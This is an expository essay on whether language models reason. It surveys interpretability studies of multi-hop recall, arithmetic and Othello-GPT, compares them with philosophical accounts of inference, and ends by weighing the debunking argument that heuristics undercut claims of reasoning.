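*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gave Gemma-2-27B prompts containing pairs of items connected only through an unstated third item. A prompt might pair national parks with capital cities without mentioning the countries. The model needed more examples than it did for one-step puzzles, but reached high accuracy with 20. The study also reports evidence that the model first represents the missing item and then uses it to find the answer.

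In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results for more recent models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon. Without writing out any steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. These tests measure behaviour and don't show how the models reach their answers, but a model seems unlikely to pick the right element so often, out of more than a hundred, without first finding the age.

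The ability is still unreliable, though. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them, and notes that models often retrieve the bridge entity without using it in higher layers. This is consistent with the results for the LLaMA-2 models, where only the first hop improved with size.

### A medical diagnosis

The routes in these studies are easy to name because each question has one intended solution. A medical case requires the model to weigh many clues. Lindsey and colleagues described a patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku who was 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous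 complication of pregnancy.

The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for it were active in the model. Pregnancy features contributed most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure features. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which could also explain the symptoms, were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. This shows that the representation of preeclampsia influenced the answer, but not that the model compared the two diagnoses as a doctor would.

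Other cases were harder to follow. Given a 45-year-old man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, the model proposed asking about chest pain. As expected, its features for heart failure received input from the swelling. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also supported the answer, and they received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two conditions, though chest pain is a good thing to ask about either way. The researchers conclude that part of the process often follows logical steps while many heuristics run in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

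### True-or-false logic

Logic problems allow a cleaner test, because researchers can change one premise and work out exactly what should follow. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses problems built from 11 rules of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. The answer is true, but it becomes false if B is changed to true. Two-hop versions require the model to work out an intermediate value first.

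The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, replacing the activity for each part of the prompt with an average, layer by layer. The facts mattered most in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers and the query in the late ones. This order was the same in all four models, and it held when the expression came before the facts. But the query came last in both versions of the prompt, so it may have mattered late because of its position. The fact tokens still influenced the answer after the early layers, and on two-hop problems they did so even in the late layers, which suggests that the models return to the premises when the problem is harder.

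The evidence covers only problems that a model got right in both the original and the altered version, so Chen and colleagues limit their claim to successful answers. When the facts came first, the Qwen3 models got both versions right on 75% to 77% of problems, compared with 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so some of the two weaker models' successes may not reflect logic. The staging shows an ordered process but doesn't identify the operation in the middle layers, which could be a general rule for "or" or many narrower rules for particular combinations.

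It is also unclear whether the ordered process for logic has anything in common with the one for the Dallas question. Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues (2025) observe in *Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* that most studies examine one model on one task. They propose comparing circuits across kinds of reasoning to see whether they overlap.

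### Which path carried the answer

Lindsey and colleagues found several paths in almost every prompt they investigated. Yang and colleagues expect a model to combine shallow associations with deeper multi-step routes in a single prediction. So even for one prompt, there is often no either-or answer to whether the model reasoned or used a shortcut.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the Texas route adds 3 points to Austin's lead over the nearest rival and the shortcut adds 1. Whether the model needs either of them depends on what everything else in the model contributes:

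| Everything else | Lead with both routes | Texas route only | Shortcut only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| −2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| −3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

In the first row, either route is enough to produce Austin. In the second, the Texas route is enough and the shortcut isn't. In the third, the model needs both. The two routes contribute the same amounts in every row, so the size of a contribution doesn't determine whether the answer depends on it. Real models are more complicated, because the effect of one component can depend on the others, and some components may compensate when an experimenter removes another.

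To find out which row applies to Dallas, researchers would have to disable each route separately. They could set the Texas features to zero, but not below, and see whether the model still answers Austin. They could then restore the Texas features and block only the direct influence of Dallas on the Austin features. Disabling both routes would show how much of Austin's lead comes from elsewhere. Repeating these tests at several strengths would help separate a route's normal role from the effect of an unusually strong intervention.

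A second kind of test changes a fact and checks whether answers that depend on it also change. If researchers edited a model to give Houston as the capital of Texas, a model that relied on the Texas route should answer Houston to the question about Dallas, while one that relied on the shortcut should still answer Austin. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which edits to single facts failed to spread to the facts that depend on them. This could mean that models store many combined answers separately, or that the editing methods change how a model answers one question without changing the knowledge it uses elsewhere.

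## When a set of heuristics counts as an algorithm

The same kind of addition circuit is a bag of heuristics for Nikankin and colleagues and an algorithm for Kantamneni and Tegmark. Part of that disagreement is about words. The terms differ in what they guarantee, what they store and what they do with an input they haven't met before:

| | Guarantee | What it stores | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
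| Memorised answer | Right for one question | The question and its answer | No help |
| Lookup table | Right for every listed input | One entry per input | No answer outside the list |
| Heuristic | None by itself | A simple rule that uses part of the information | Gives an answer, which may be wrong |
| Algorithm | Right for every input in a stated range | A procedure | Works on any input in the range |

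Computer scientists often use "algorithm" for any definite procedure, whether or not its results are right. Every language model is an algorithm in that sense, so the stricter sense in the table is more useful here.

Whether a rule counts as a heuristic or an algorithm also depends on the task. A rule that reports a number's last digit is an algorithm for telling whether the number is even, but only a heuristic for identifying the number.

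### Borderline cases

A complete table of the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries and is never wrong, so within that range it meets the definition of an algorithm. Unlike column addition, the table has to grow to handle longer numbers. It needs a million entries for numbers up to 999, and 100 times as many for each further digit. Column addition needs only the 100 one-digit sums and a rule for carrying, however long the numbers are. Since column addition itself uses a lookup table, finding one inside a model doesn't show that the model has no algorithm.

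The extreme case is Blockhead, a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. It converses intelligently by looking up each input in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reply that language models aren't literally like this, because they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that is absent from their training data. For example, Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, note that Llama 3 8B gets about half of its sums right when it adds seven two-digit numbers. There are about 10¹⁴ such sums, far more than any training text could contain.

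Single neurons can be hard to classify too. Nikankin and colleagues list one that raises the scores of the tokens "5", "005" and "05" more than those of any other tokens. Their procedure classified it in two ways, as a neuron for results that match the pattern 005 and as a neuron for results from 4 to 6. But a neuron that promotes only the answer 5 could equally be an entry in a lookup table.

A harder case is a procedure that usually works. When a person adds in columns and sometimes forgets to carry, we say she uses the algorithm but makes slips. A model that gets 98% of its sums right might be doing the same, or it might be using rules that work for only 98% of sums. The pattern of errors may differ between the two, even though the score is the same.

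### Two partial rules that give an exact answer

This example is a derivation, not a finding about any model. Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain each last digit exactly once. Suppose one rule estimates a sum as E, and we take the window from E − 4 to E + 5. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 gives the window 88 to 97, which leaves ten candidates. Another rule gives the last digit, 5, which on its own leaves 85, 95, 105 and so on. Only 95 satisfies both rules.

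This works whenever the true sum lies inside the window, which depends on how the estimate is made. One way is to round one of the numbers to the nearest ten, with halves rounded down, and leave the other alone. Then 36+59 becomes 36+60 = 96, the window is 92 to 101, and the answer is 95. This rounding lowers the sum by at most 5 or raises it by at most 4, so the true sum is always inside the window. The combined method is therefore right for every pair of whole numbers, which makes it an algorithm, even though each of its two rules alone is only a heuristic for the sum.

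Now round both numbers. The estimate is 40+60 = 100, the window is 96 to 105, and the answer is 105, which is wrong by exactly ten. If S is the true sum, A the answer and e = E − S the error of the estimate, then

A − S = 10 × ⌊(e + 5)/10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The answer is right for e from −5 to 4, ten too high for e from 5 to 14, and ten too low for e from −15 to −6. A model that added this way would make such errors whether or not the sum needed a carry.

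A model adds up scores instead of strictly ruling candidates out, but the result can be the same. Suppose each step away from the estimate subtracts c points and the right last digit adds d points. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the number 95 scores d − 3c, 85 scores d − 7c and 92 scores 0. As long as d is more than 5c, the number that the window method picks gets the highest score.

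The window stays ten wide when the numbers get longer, so the estimate has to become more precise:

| Size of the total | Allowed error of about 5, as a share of the total |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% |

Computing more digits exactly would relax this requirement. If the last three digits are exact, the window can be 1,000 wide, and an estimate of a total near a million can be off by up to about 0.05%. But getting three digits right requires carrying between them. A method that works for numbers of any length has to handle carries in either the estimate or the digits.

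A result from Kantamneni and Tegmark shows how much an exact last digit helps. They fitted a straight line very closely (R² = 0.997) to GPT-J's internal activity for the numbers 0 to 99, then added numbers by adding their positions on the line. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. An estimate used alone has to be within half a unit of the right answer, but with an exact last digit it only has to be within five. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models represent numbers on circles as a built-in protection against this kind of imprecision.

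### What models' wrong sums look like

GPT-J's errors on two-digit sums fit the derivation well. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. If forgotten carries caused the low answers, those answers should be more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. This doesn't prove that carrying plays no part, but we would expect it if the model had a good last digit and a poor estimate. They trace the errors to the final scores, which rise and fall with a period of ten, so the numbers ten above and ten below the right one also score highly. The scores also tend to fall as numbers get larger, which would explain why the low errors are more common.

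Llama 3 8B appears to use more than two rules. Levy and Geva gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000, and most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. For a sum whose answer is 833, it is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. A rough estimate that was off by about 200 would often give 623 or 643 instead of 633, so something besides the estimate must help determine the tens digit. Levy and Geva also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read numbers from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time, but recovered the number as a single quantity less than 1% of the time. When they altered the activity to add 5 to one digit, the model produced exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, though about half came close. The model therefore uses the separate digits, but it may use other information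 too.

If a model adds long numbers from left to right and judges each carry from a rough estimate of what is to come, it should fail most often when the next column adds up to 9 or 10, on either side of the point where a carry is needed. (The full window method does not predict this, because an exact last digit gives the estimate the same room for error whatever the total.) Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) call these cases close carries in *AI-rithmetic*. They gave seven models 10,000 sums each, with numbers of 1 to 100 digits, and told the models to write only the answer. Accuracy fell with length for every model except one that could run code. Carrying wrongly at a 9 or failing to carry at a 10 was far more common than any other carrying error, and these mistakes made up most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors.

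Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found a similar pattern with three-digit tokens. When numbers were split into tokens from right to left, 24 of the 25 wrong answers were off by one in some digit, nearly always the last digit of a token, which receives the carry from the next token.

Another explanation for the errors at 9 and 10 is that the model may have to look several columns ahead, because whether a column that sums to 9 carries depends on whether the column to its right does. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) gives some support to this. It tested small transformers on 20-digit sums, longer than those they had trained on, and almost all the failures involved at least three carries, with at least two in a row.

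Bie and colleagues also asked whether close-carry errors look like random slips. If a model fails at each close carry with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and the 15 close carries typical of 75-digit numbers, that is about 86%. The number of close carries that models got right before their first mistake roughly fit this pattern, with Gemma 3 27B fitting it particularly well. These models therefore look like the person who adds in columns and slips, except that they slip mostly on one type of column. Bie and colleagues conclude, however, that the models have not found a reliable implementation of addition.

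GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly made a different kind of error, shifting one number by a few places before adding. Some of the models tested can also work through hidden steps before answering, so their mistakes may not come from a single forward pass. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### A board game model with two descriptions

Othello shows the same ambiguity outside arithmetic. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal ones. Millière and Buckner describe why many people took it to have a world model, meaning an internal representation that preserves the structure of what it represents and that the model's behaviour depends on. Researchers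 could read the state of each square from the model's activity, and when they edited that activity to flip a square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post by interpretability researchers, examines how the model computes its internal representation of the board. One neuron follows the rule that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule applies only to that part of the board, and it is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player who just moved, though later layers usually correct the error. The researchers think the model computes the board by combining many such rules, but they can't rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

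The later layers, which pick the legal moves, are closer to an exact method. There are 1,036 disc patterns that make some move legal, 15 to 18 for each square, and a move is legal exactly when one of the patterns for its square is on the board. The researchers found neurons in three layers that detected 75% of the patterns almost perfectly, and about 91% under a looser standard. The model's most likely move is illegal about 0.01% of the time. If the neurons detected every pattern without error, and the board they read from were correct, this set of rules would be an algorithm for legal moves, even though it would be a list of local checks with no general rule for lines.

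A reader replied to the post that a transformer may not be able to use a more elegant method. The model finishes working out the board at a certain layer, which is too late to use the finished boards from earlier positions to work out the current one, so it has to rely on partial guesses. A general rule for spotting lines would also have to be applied separately at every square within one pass, which might take as much machinery as the separate rules.

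Both descriptions of Othello-GPT are true, but they have different uses. The board description lets us predict what happens when someone flips a square. The rule description is better for finding the rare positions where the model fails, since these are probably where several local rules misfire together. Millière and Buckner point out that the rules are also evidence against Othello-GPT having a world model in a stronger sense, one that is coherent as a whole and respects all the game's constraints.

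### Whether every competence is a bag of heuristics

Some interpretability researchers go further and argue that neural networks consist entirely of heuristics. A single layer can only compute something fairly simple, such as a lookup or a rule that applies when two conditions are met. A network handles new problems by combining such rules across its layers in new ways. Planning and world models would then be large arrangements of heuristics, and larger models would be better mainly because they have more rules and combine them better. If this is right, finding heuristics behind an ability is no reason to doubt it, since researchers would find them behind every ability.

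The argument's weakness is that almost any computation can be broken down into heuristics if there is no limit on their number. Its defenders admit this and rely instead on the testable claim that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics. They also admit that simple rules are easier to find than computations spread across many components, so the number of rules found so far is weak evidence that models use nothing else.

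The argument also uses "heuristic" too broadly. If "if both of these, then that" is a heuristic, so is every logic gate in a pocket calculator, yet the calculator adds exactly. In this broad sense, a heuristic is just a simple part, and a collection of heuristics can be an algorithm. In the narrower sense used in the table, a rule is a heuristic for a particular question if it uses too little information to settle the answer, however tidy the mechanism is, so "near 92" is a heuristic for 36+59. A rule can therefore be a heuristic for one question and not for another, and a system built from heuristics isn't necessarily a heuristic itself, as the window method shows.

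Researchers can still ask whether a whole system relies purely on simple heuristics or has learned something like search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, examines this question in the network behind the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It reports that the network internally represents the best future moves, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Someone who thinks the network uses only heuristics can describe the look-ahead as more heuristics, which recognise sequences of moves. To test that, researchers would have to check whether the look-ahead works for sequences unlike those in the training games.

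## What the word reasoning requires

Whether a mechanism is an algorithm doesn't determine whether it reasons. A pocket calculator follows an exact algorithm, but few people would say that it reasons. A doctor who suspects pneumonia from a few symptoms may be using a rule of thumb, but most people would say that she is reasoning. Philosophers who try to explain the difference usually discuss inference, which is moving from some thoughts to another. They disagree about how much inference requires.

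Four cases show the disagreement over what reasoning requires. The first is a machine like Blockhead, which looks up every answer in a giant table. The second is the pair of paths Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to get 95 from 36+59, and the third is the same model's steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The fourth is a child who adds 36 and 59 in columns as her teacher showed her, writing the 5 and carrying the 1, without knowing why the method works.

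### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The most demanding account is the Taking Condition, which the philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed in 2014. Under this condition, a thinker infers only if she takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) explains that he wants so strong a condition because he is interested in the notion of inference that matters when we judge whether people are rational. Someone who infers in this sense makes the premises her reason for believing the conclusion, so her belief can rest on good or bad reasons. Other people can also hold her responsible for reasoning badly, though not for digesting badly, because she doesn't control her digestion.

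Boghossian gives an example of a transition between thoughts that doesn't count as reasoning. Whenever a depressive man thinks that he is having fun, he goes on to think about all the suffering in the world. The content of the first thought triggers the second, but he doesn't treat his fun as evidence of suffering.

The condition doesn't require a thinker to know why the premises support the conclusion, only that it seem to her that they do. She need not have this thought consciously. Someone who once learned the rules for using a phone still follows them tacitly when he uses it with his mind on other things, and Boghossian thinks that quick everyday inferences work the same way. He includes children, such as a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees a girl's bicycle against one tree and concludes that she must be behind another. He excludes unconscious processing in the visual system and probably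 all non-human animals. He also excludes machines, because we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning.

A long-standing objection is that the condition starts an infinite regress. If a thinker needs the thought that the premises support the conclusion, it seems she must infer the conclusion from the premises together with that thought. This inference would need a further thought of the same kind, and so on. Boghossian replies that some general states control behaviour directly. A tennis player who intends to play a backhand whenever the ball comes to her left doesn't have to infer, each time, that she should play one now. Shea (2024), in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, proposes a middle position, in which the thinker feels that the conclusion follows and needs no further belief about it.

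The reason for excluding language models is a more serious difficulty. If machines don't infer because nobody holds them responsible, no discovery about a circuit could show that they do. Boghossian acknowledges that he stipulated which notion of inference he is interested in, and he allows that a looser notion may well account for what people call inference in machines. Millière and Buckner describe another reason for excluding language models. On some demanding accounts, reasoning is a change in beliefs or intentions, and it is controversial whether language models have either. These accounts at least make the answer depend on facts about the models.

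### Steps that follow a logical rule

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions* (2018), ask what kind of mental process inference is, leaving aside the question of good reasons. They want an account that covers unconscious inference, because experiments suggest that people do it. In one, people read a sentence of the form "If p then q" for two and a half seconds and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, with other images before and after to keep them from noticing it. This made q easier to process, but seeing q instead did not make p easier to process. A mere association between p and q would be expected to work in both directions, while the logical rule works only from p to q.

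The core of their account is the bare inferential transition, a step from one mental representation to another. Both representations must have parts that combine as words do in a sentence. A built-in rule must produce the second from the first because of how the parts are arranged, with nothing else intervening. The rule must also be logical, meaning it ignores what the parts are about. Going from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow" qualifies because the same step works for a red car or a tall man. A system that always goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" by a built-in routine is not inferring, because its rule is about rain and streets.

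Many familiar steps in thought are hard to classify as inference or association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured" as an inference only if the thinker also represents the fact that red things are coloured and uses it as a premise. Otherwise they call it an association. On their account, an inference responds to evidence, so someone who discovers that bananas are really red will stop inferring "it's yellow" from "it's a banana". An association doesn't respond to evidence, and weakens only when one of the thoughts repeatedly occurs without the other.

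On this account, success rates are weak evidence of whether a system reasons. A mind can have a logical rule built in and still break it often, because of limited memory or interference from other systems. It can also conform to the rule regularly by association, without having it built in.

The account is most open to challenge in requiring thoughts to have a sentence-like structure. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume this structure and offer the success of their theory as a reason to believe in it. A critic can reply that a system using other representations, such as maps, might respond to evidence just as flexibly, and that it would be arbitrary to deny that such a system infers.

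### One procedure for every content

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, draws a broader distinction. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, the validity of a content-specific computation depends on the particular contents of its inputs and outputs. A non-content-specific computation applies the same procedure whatever the contents are. A language model that has learned to continue "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" is performing a content-specific computation, because that link doesn't show how to continue any other sentence.

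Shea wanted to explain what basic neural networks lacked. Training gives such a network many separate dispositions, each linking some region of inputs to an output. Because these are largely unrelated, learning a new one can destroy the old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The advantage is speed, since a trained network responds without searching or working anything out. Shea argues that human conceptual thought combines content-specific and non-content-specific computation, so his distinction doesn't by itself define reasoning. It does if we add that a step counts as inference only when it is non-content-specific.

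Language models may be able to meet that standard. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that researchers trained for one formal task, using short programs in which one variable takes its value from another, which takes its value from a third. The transformer first relied on shallow heuristics, then learned to follow the chain whatever the variables were called. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence of a general circuit for syllogisms in ordinary language models, which other parts of the model can override when the logical conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world.

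One problem with the distinction is that how a computation is classified depends on the level of description. Every neural network multiplies, adds and passes on numbers by the same procedure for every input, so at that level all its computation is non-content-specific. Shea's claims concern a higher level, the patterns of activity across a whole layer, because that is where a network does what its training selected it to do. But researchers who study language models disagree about which patterns are the right ones to describe. The standard also seems too easy to meet in one respect, since a pocket calculator meets it.

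### The least demanding standards

The piping plover, a bird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops performing for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. Some philosophers call this reasoning, though Boghossian doesn't. In 2019 Buckner proposed a minimum standard for inference that flexible behaviour in animals without language could meet. On this view, as Millière and Buckner describe it, an animal can infer without sentence-like representations or logical rules. It can use rich representations such as mental maps to judge how similar a situation is to others, and it can be guided by "ecologically rational" heuristics, rules of thumb that work well in its environment. A language model would meet this standard if its steps were guided by general procedures sensitive to the structure of its internal representations. Merely activating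 memorised pairs of inputs and outputs would not be enough.

An obvious worry is that so low a bound counts association as inference. The depressive's thoughts also depend on content, and nobody would call that transition an inference. A defender can answer that the depressive's habit is not a good guide to anything in his environment. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025), which also bases inference on ecological norms of rationality, responds to a similar worry by replacing a sharp line with a continuum, from merely causal transitions to conscious inference in words. Where a transition falls depends on the kind of system, the information it draws on and the task its output serves. This avoids the counterexample, but it leaves "does the model reason?" without a yes-or-no answer.

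People who test AI systems often use a simpler standard, usually without stating it, by which a system reasons if it solves problems that take several steps. Competition mathematics, logic puzzles and analogies all count as reasoning problems. This standard lets testers mark answers without agreeing on a theory of the mind or looking inside the system. But right answers don't guarantee a general ability. Millière and Buckner give the example of models that solved advanced mathematics but failed on variations of the question whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Testers can respond by using new problems, but then they are treating the answers as evidence of a further ability, not as all there is to reasoning.

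### The verdicts on the four cases

An asterisk marks a verdict that follows directly from something these philosophers say about machines or memorised answers. The other verdicts come from applying their definitions to cases they don't discuss, and the philosophers might disagree with some.

| Standard | Stored answers | 36+59 circuit | Dallas to Austin | Child adding by rote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
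| Taking Condition | No* | No* | No* | Yes, if she takes the steps to settle the answer |
| Bare inferential transition | No | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, while she is applying the rule |
| Non-content-specific computation | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Buckner's lower bound | No* | Yes | Yes, through Texas | Yes |
| Solves multi-step problems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Stored answers.** Only the standard used in AI testing counts the table as reasoning, because a complete table would pass every test. Boghossian excludes it because it is a machine. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum exclude it because each entry, like the routine that goes from rain to wet streets, is a built-in step about one particular subject. Shea's distinction excludes it because an entry for one question doesn't help answer another. Looking up an entry is the same act for every question, so someone could call the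 machine non-content-specific at that level of description. But the relevant step, from question to answer, depends on content.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its two paths look a little like premises: the total is near 92 and ends in 5, so it is 95. But the model reaches 95 by raising the scores of particular numbers, and there is no evidence that it represents either premise in a sentence-like form or applies a logical rule. The step is therefore probably not a bare inferential transition. Shea's distinction gives a mixed verdict. The feature for "6 plus 9" leads to "ends in 5" and does not help with 4 plus 7, but it works the same way for minutes in an astronomical table as for a bare sum. If the model adds by turning clock hands, as Kantamneni and Tegmark propose for smaller models, one formula covers all the numbers and the case for reasoning is stronger. On Buckner's account,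 it is enough that the rules generalise across many sums and that the model combines them in a way that suits the task.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's discussion of red apples applies to the Dallas-to-Austin case. Texas features are active between Dallas and Austin, but this doesn't show that the model uses an intermediate premise, because a representation of Texas is not a representation of the fact that Dallas is in Texas. The model may store that fact only as a strong connection between the Dallas and Texas features, which is not a premise. The swap of Texas for California is some evidence that the model does use one, because the model could apply "capital" to a different state. This suggests parts that recombine, but it leaves open whether the model has one operation for finding capitals or a separate link for each state.

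Their test for association suggests a variant of the proposed Houston edit, in which researchers would state the new capital in the prompt and leave the model unchanged. A model that infers should use the new fact. The prompt would also have to change the capitals of several other states, so that a model couldn't succeed by copying the only new capital mentioned. On Buckner's account, the route through Texas counts more easily as reasoning because it works for other places, while the shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin looks like a memorised pair.

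A child who adds by rote can still satisfy Boghossian's Taking Condition, which requires her to take it that the steps lead to the right answer, but not to know why they do. If she writes digits where her teacher told her to and has no view about whether 95 is the total, she fails. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, she infers when she thinks "if a column comes to ten or more, carry 1", sees that this column comes to 15, and concludes that she should carry. With practice, this step may become an association that still feels like an inference. The beginner would then be inferring and the fluent adder might not be, which some readers will regard as a reason to doubt the account. She counts as reasoning under both Shea's distinction and Buckner's lower bound because the same steps work for any digits, even though she recalls the sum of 6 and 9.

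### Where heuristics matter

Finding heuristics in a model affects some of these verdicts but not others. It makes no difference under the Taking Condition. Claude 3.5 Haiku would fail that condition even if it added in columns and carried, while a person who thinks "it's about 92 and it ends in 5, so it's 95" satisfies it. Heuristics also make no difference if reasoning is judged only by whether the answers are correct, but by that standard the model does reason.

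Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, among others, require reasoning to involve computation that is not content-specific, so heuristics can count against reasoning when they are tied to particular contents. The rule "6 plus 9 ends in 5" is content-specific because it applies to only one pair of digits, even though it is exact. "Round one number to the nearest ten and add" is approximate but applies to every pair of numbers. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account would probably exclude even an exact addition procedure if it were a built-in routine about numbers. So calling a mechanism a bag of heuristics does not establish whether it meets the requirement. An interpretability study would also need to show how far each rule is tied to particular contents.

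Buckner counts the use of suitable heuristics as one form of inference. On this view, a model that uses them may still be reasoning, and only finding that it had nothing but memorised pairs would count against that.

### The argument that models only imitate abduction

A separate argument concerns abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a possible cause, as when someone finds the lawn wet and supposes that it rained. In inference to the best explanation, the reasoner also compares several possible explanations and accepts the one that best accounts for the evidence. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models produce text that looks like abduction without performing it.

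Their argument turns on what the probabilities are about. Some philosophers think that inference to the best explanation amounts to choosing the hypothesis *h* that is most probable given the evidence *e*:

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

The first factor on the right is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and the second is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. A language model instead computes the probability of the next token given the preceding text. The two calculations can favor the same explanation because people have written down many good explanations. If someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, the model may mention a weak battery and thick oil, then pick the battery as the most likely cause. Floridi and colleagues hold that it does this because people who explain car trouble typically write that way. The model cannot check whether the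 battery is flat. They add that models tend to offer an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information, which they call over-abduction.

The paper answers five objections. The first is that a comparison with abduction is misleading if models don't infer at all. The paper replies that the comparison concerns the models' output, which resembles abduction systematically because the models learned from human explanations. Another objection is that models sometimes beat people on reasoning tests. The paper replies that the models may have seen many similar problems, and that humans adapt to an unfamiliar change where a model may fail. For this reply, it mainly cites tests of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its explanation is also hard to refute, because it treats a success as a learned pattern and a failure as the absence of reasoning. The paper doesn't describe a result that would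 count as genuine abduction.

Another objection is that abduction needs common sense and knowledge of causes, which models lack. Floridi and colleagues concede that models have learned a great deal about causes from language. A model can name fire as the cause of smoke, but it has never seen either. They reply to the complaint that model output is often incoherent by saying that better models are more coherent because of scale and broader training data. Millière and Buckner's description differs in including a later stage of training that teaches models to write out steps before answering.

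The last objection is that the argument may not apply to other kinds of model. Floridi and colleagues limit their claim to models that work by completing text. They note that GPT-5.1 was still one of these, since its hidden reasoning also consists of tokens. They say that if future models needed a special component for abduction, that would only confirm that current models lack it.

Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer that a model only predicts tokens just because its initial training rewarded it for predicting tokens. Researchers have to study the trained model to find out what it learned to do in order to predict them. The preeclampsia case is relevant evidence, because an unstated diagnosis influences the answer, and that is hard to describe as only stringing together probable sentences. It still falls short of inference to the best explanation, which would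 require comparing that diagnosis with other possible diagnoses.

Part of the disagreement is again about the word "reasoning". Floridi and colleagues grant that models can recombine known pieces in new ways and that this may seem a rudimentary form of reasoning, but they prefer to call it statistical inference. They require a reasoner to understand its explanations and check them against the world, which puts them closer to Boghossian than to Buckner. They also acknowledge that their description of models as stochastic or abductive may miss some nuances, and that they have not explored mechanisms such as memory and attention.

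## The debunking argument, premise by premise

On some accounts of reasoning it makes no difference whether a model uses heuristics, and on others it matters a great deal. The debunking argument seems to avoid this disagreement, because it doesn't begin with a definition of reasoning. It begins with the evidence that leads people to say that models reason:

1. We credit a model with reasoning on a task because its answers are the ones that a stepwise procedure would give.
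2. Interpretability research shows that heuristics produced those answers.
3. The heuristics are enough to explain the answers.
4. Nothing else supports the claim that the model reasons on the task.
5. So that claim is unsupported.

Someone could accept all five steps and still think the model may reason. Many sceptics draw the stronger conclusion that it doesn't, but this requires an extra premise, such as the claim that answers produced by heuristics never come from reasoning.

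### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a belief. Suppose a friend tells you it is raining at your house, and you then learn that she is abroad. You have lost your reason for thinking it is raining, but you have no reason to think it is dry. Pollock called this undercutting. If a neighbour phones to say your garden is dry, you have a reason to think your belief is false, which he called rebutting. The five steps undercut the claim that the model reasons, while the stronger conclusion, that it does not reason, rebuts it.

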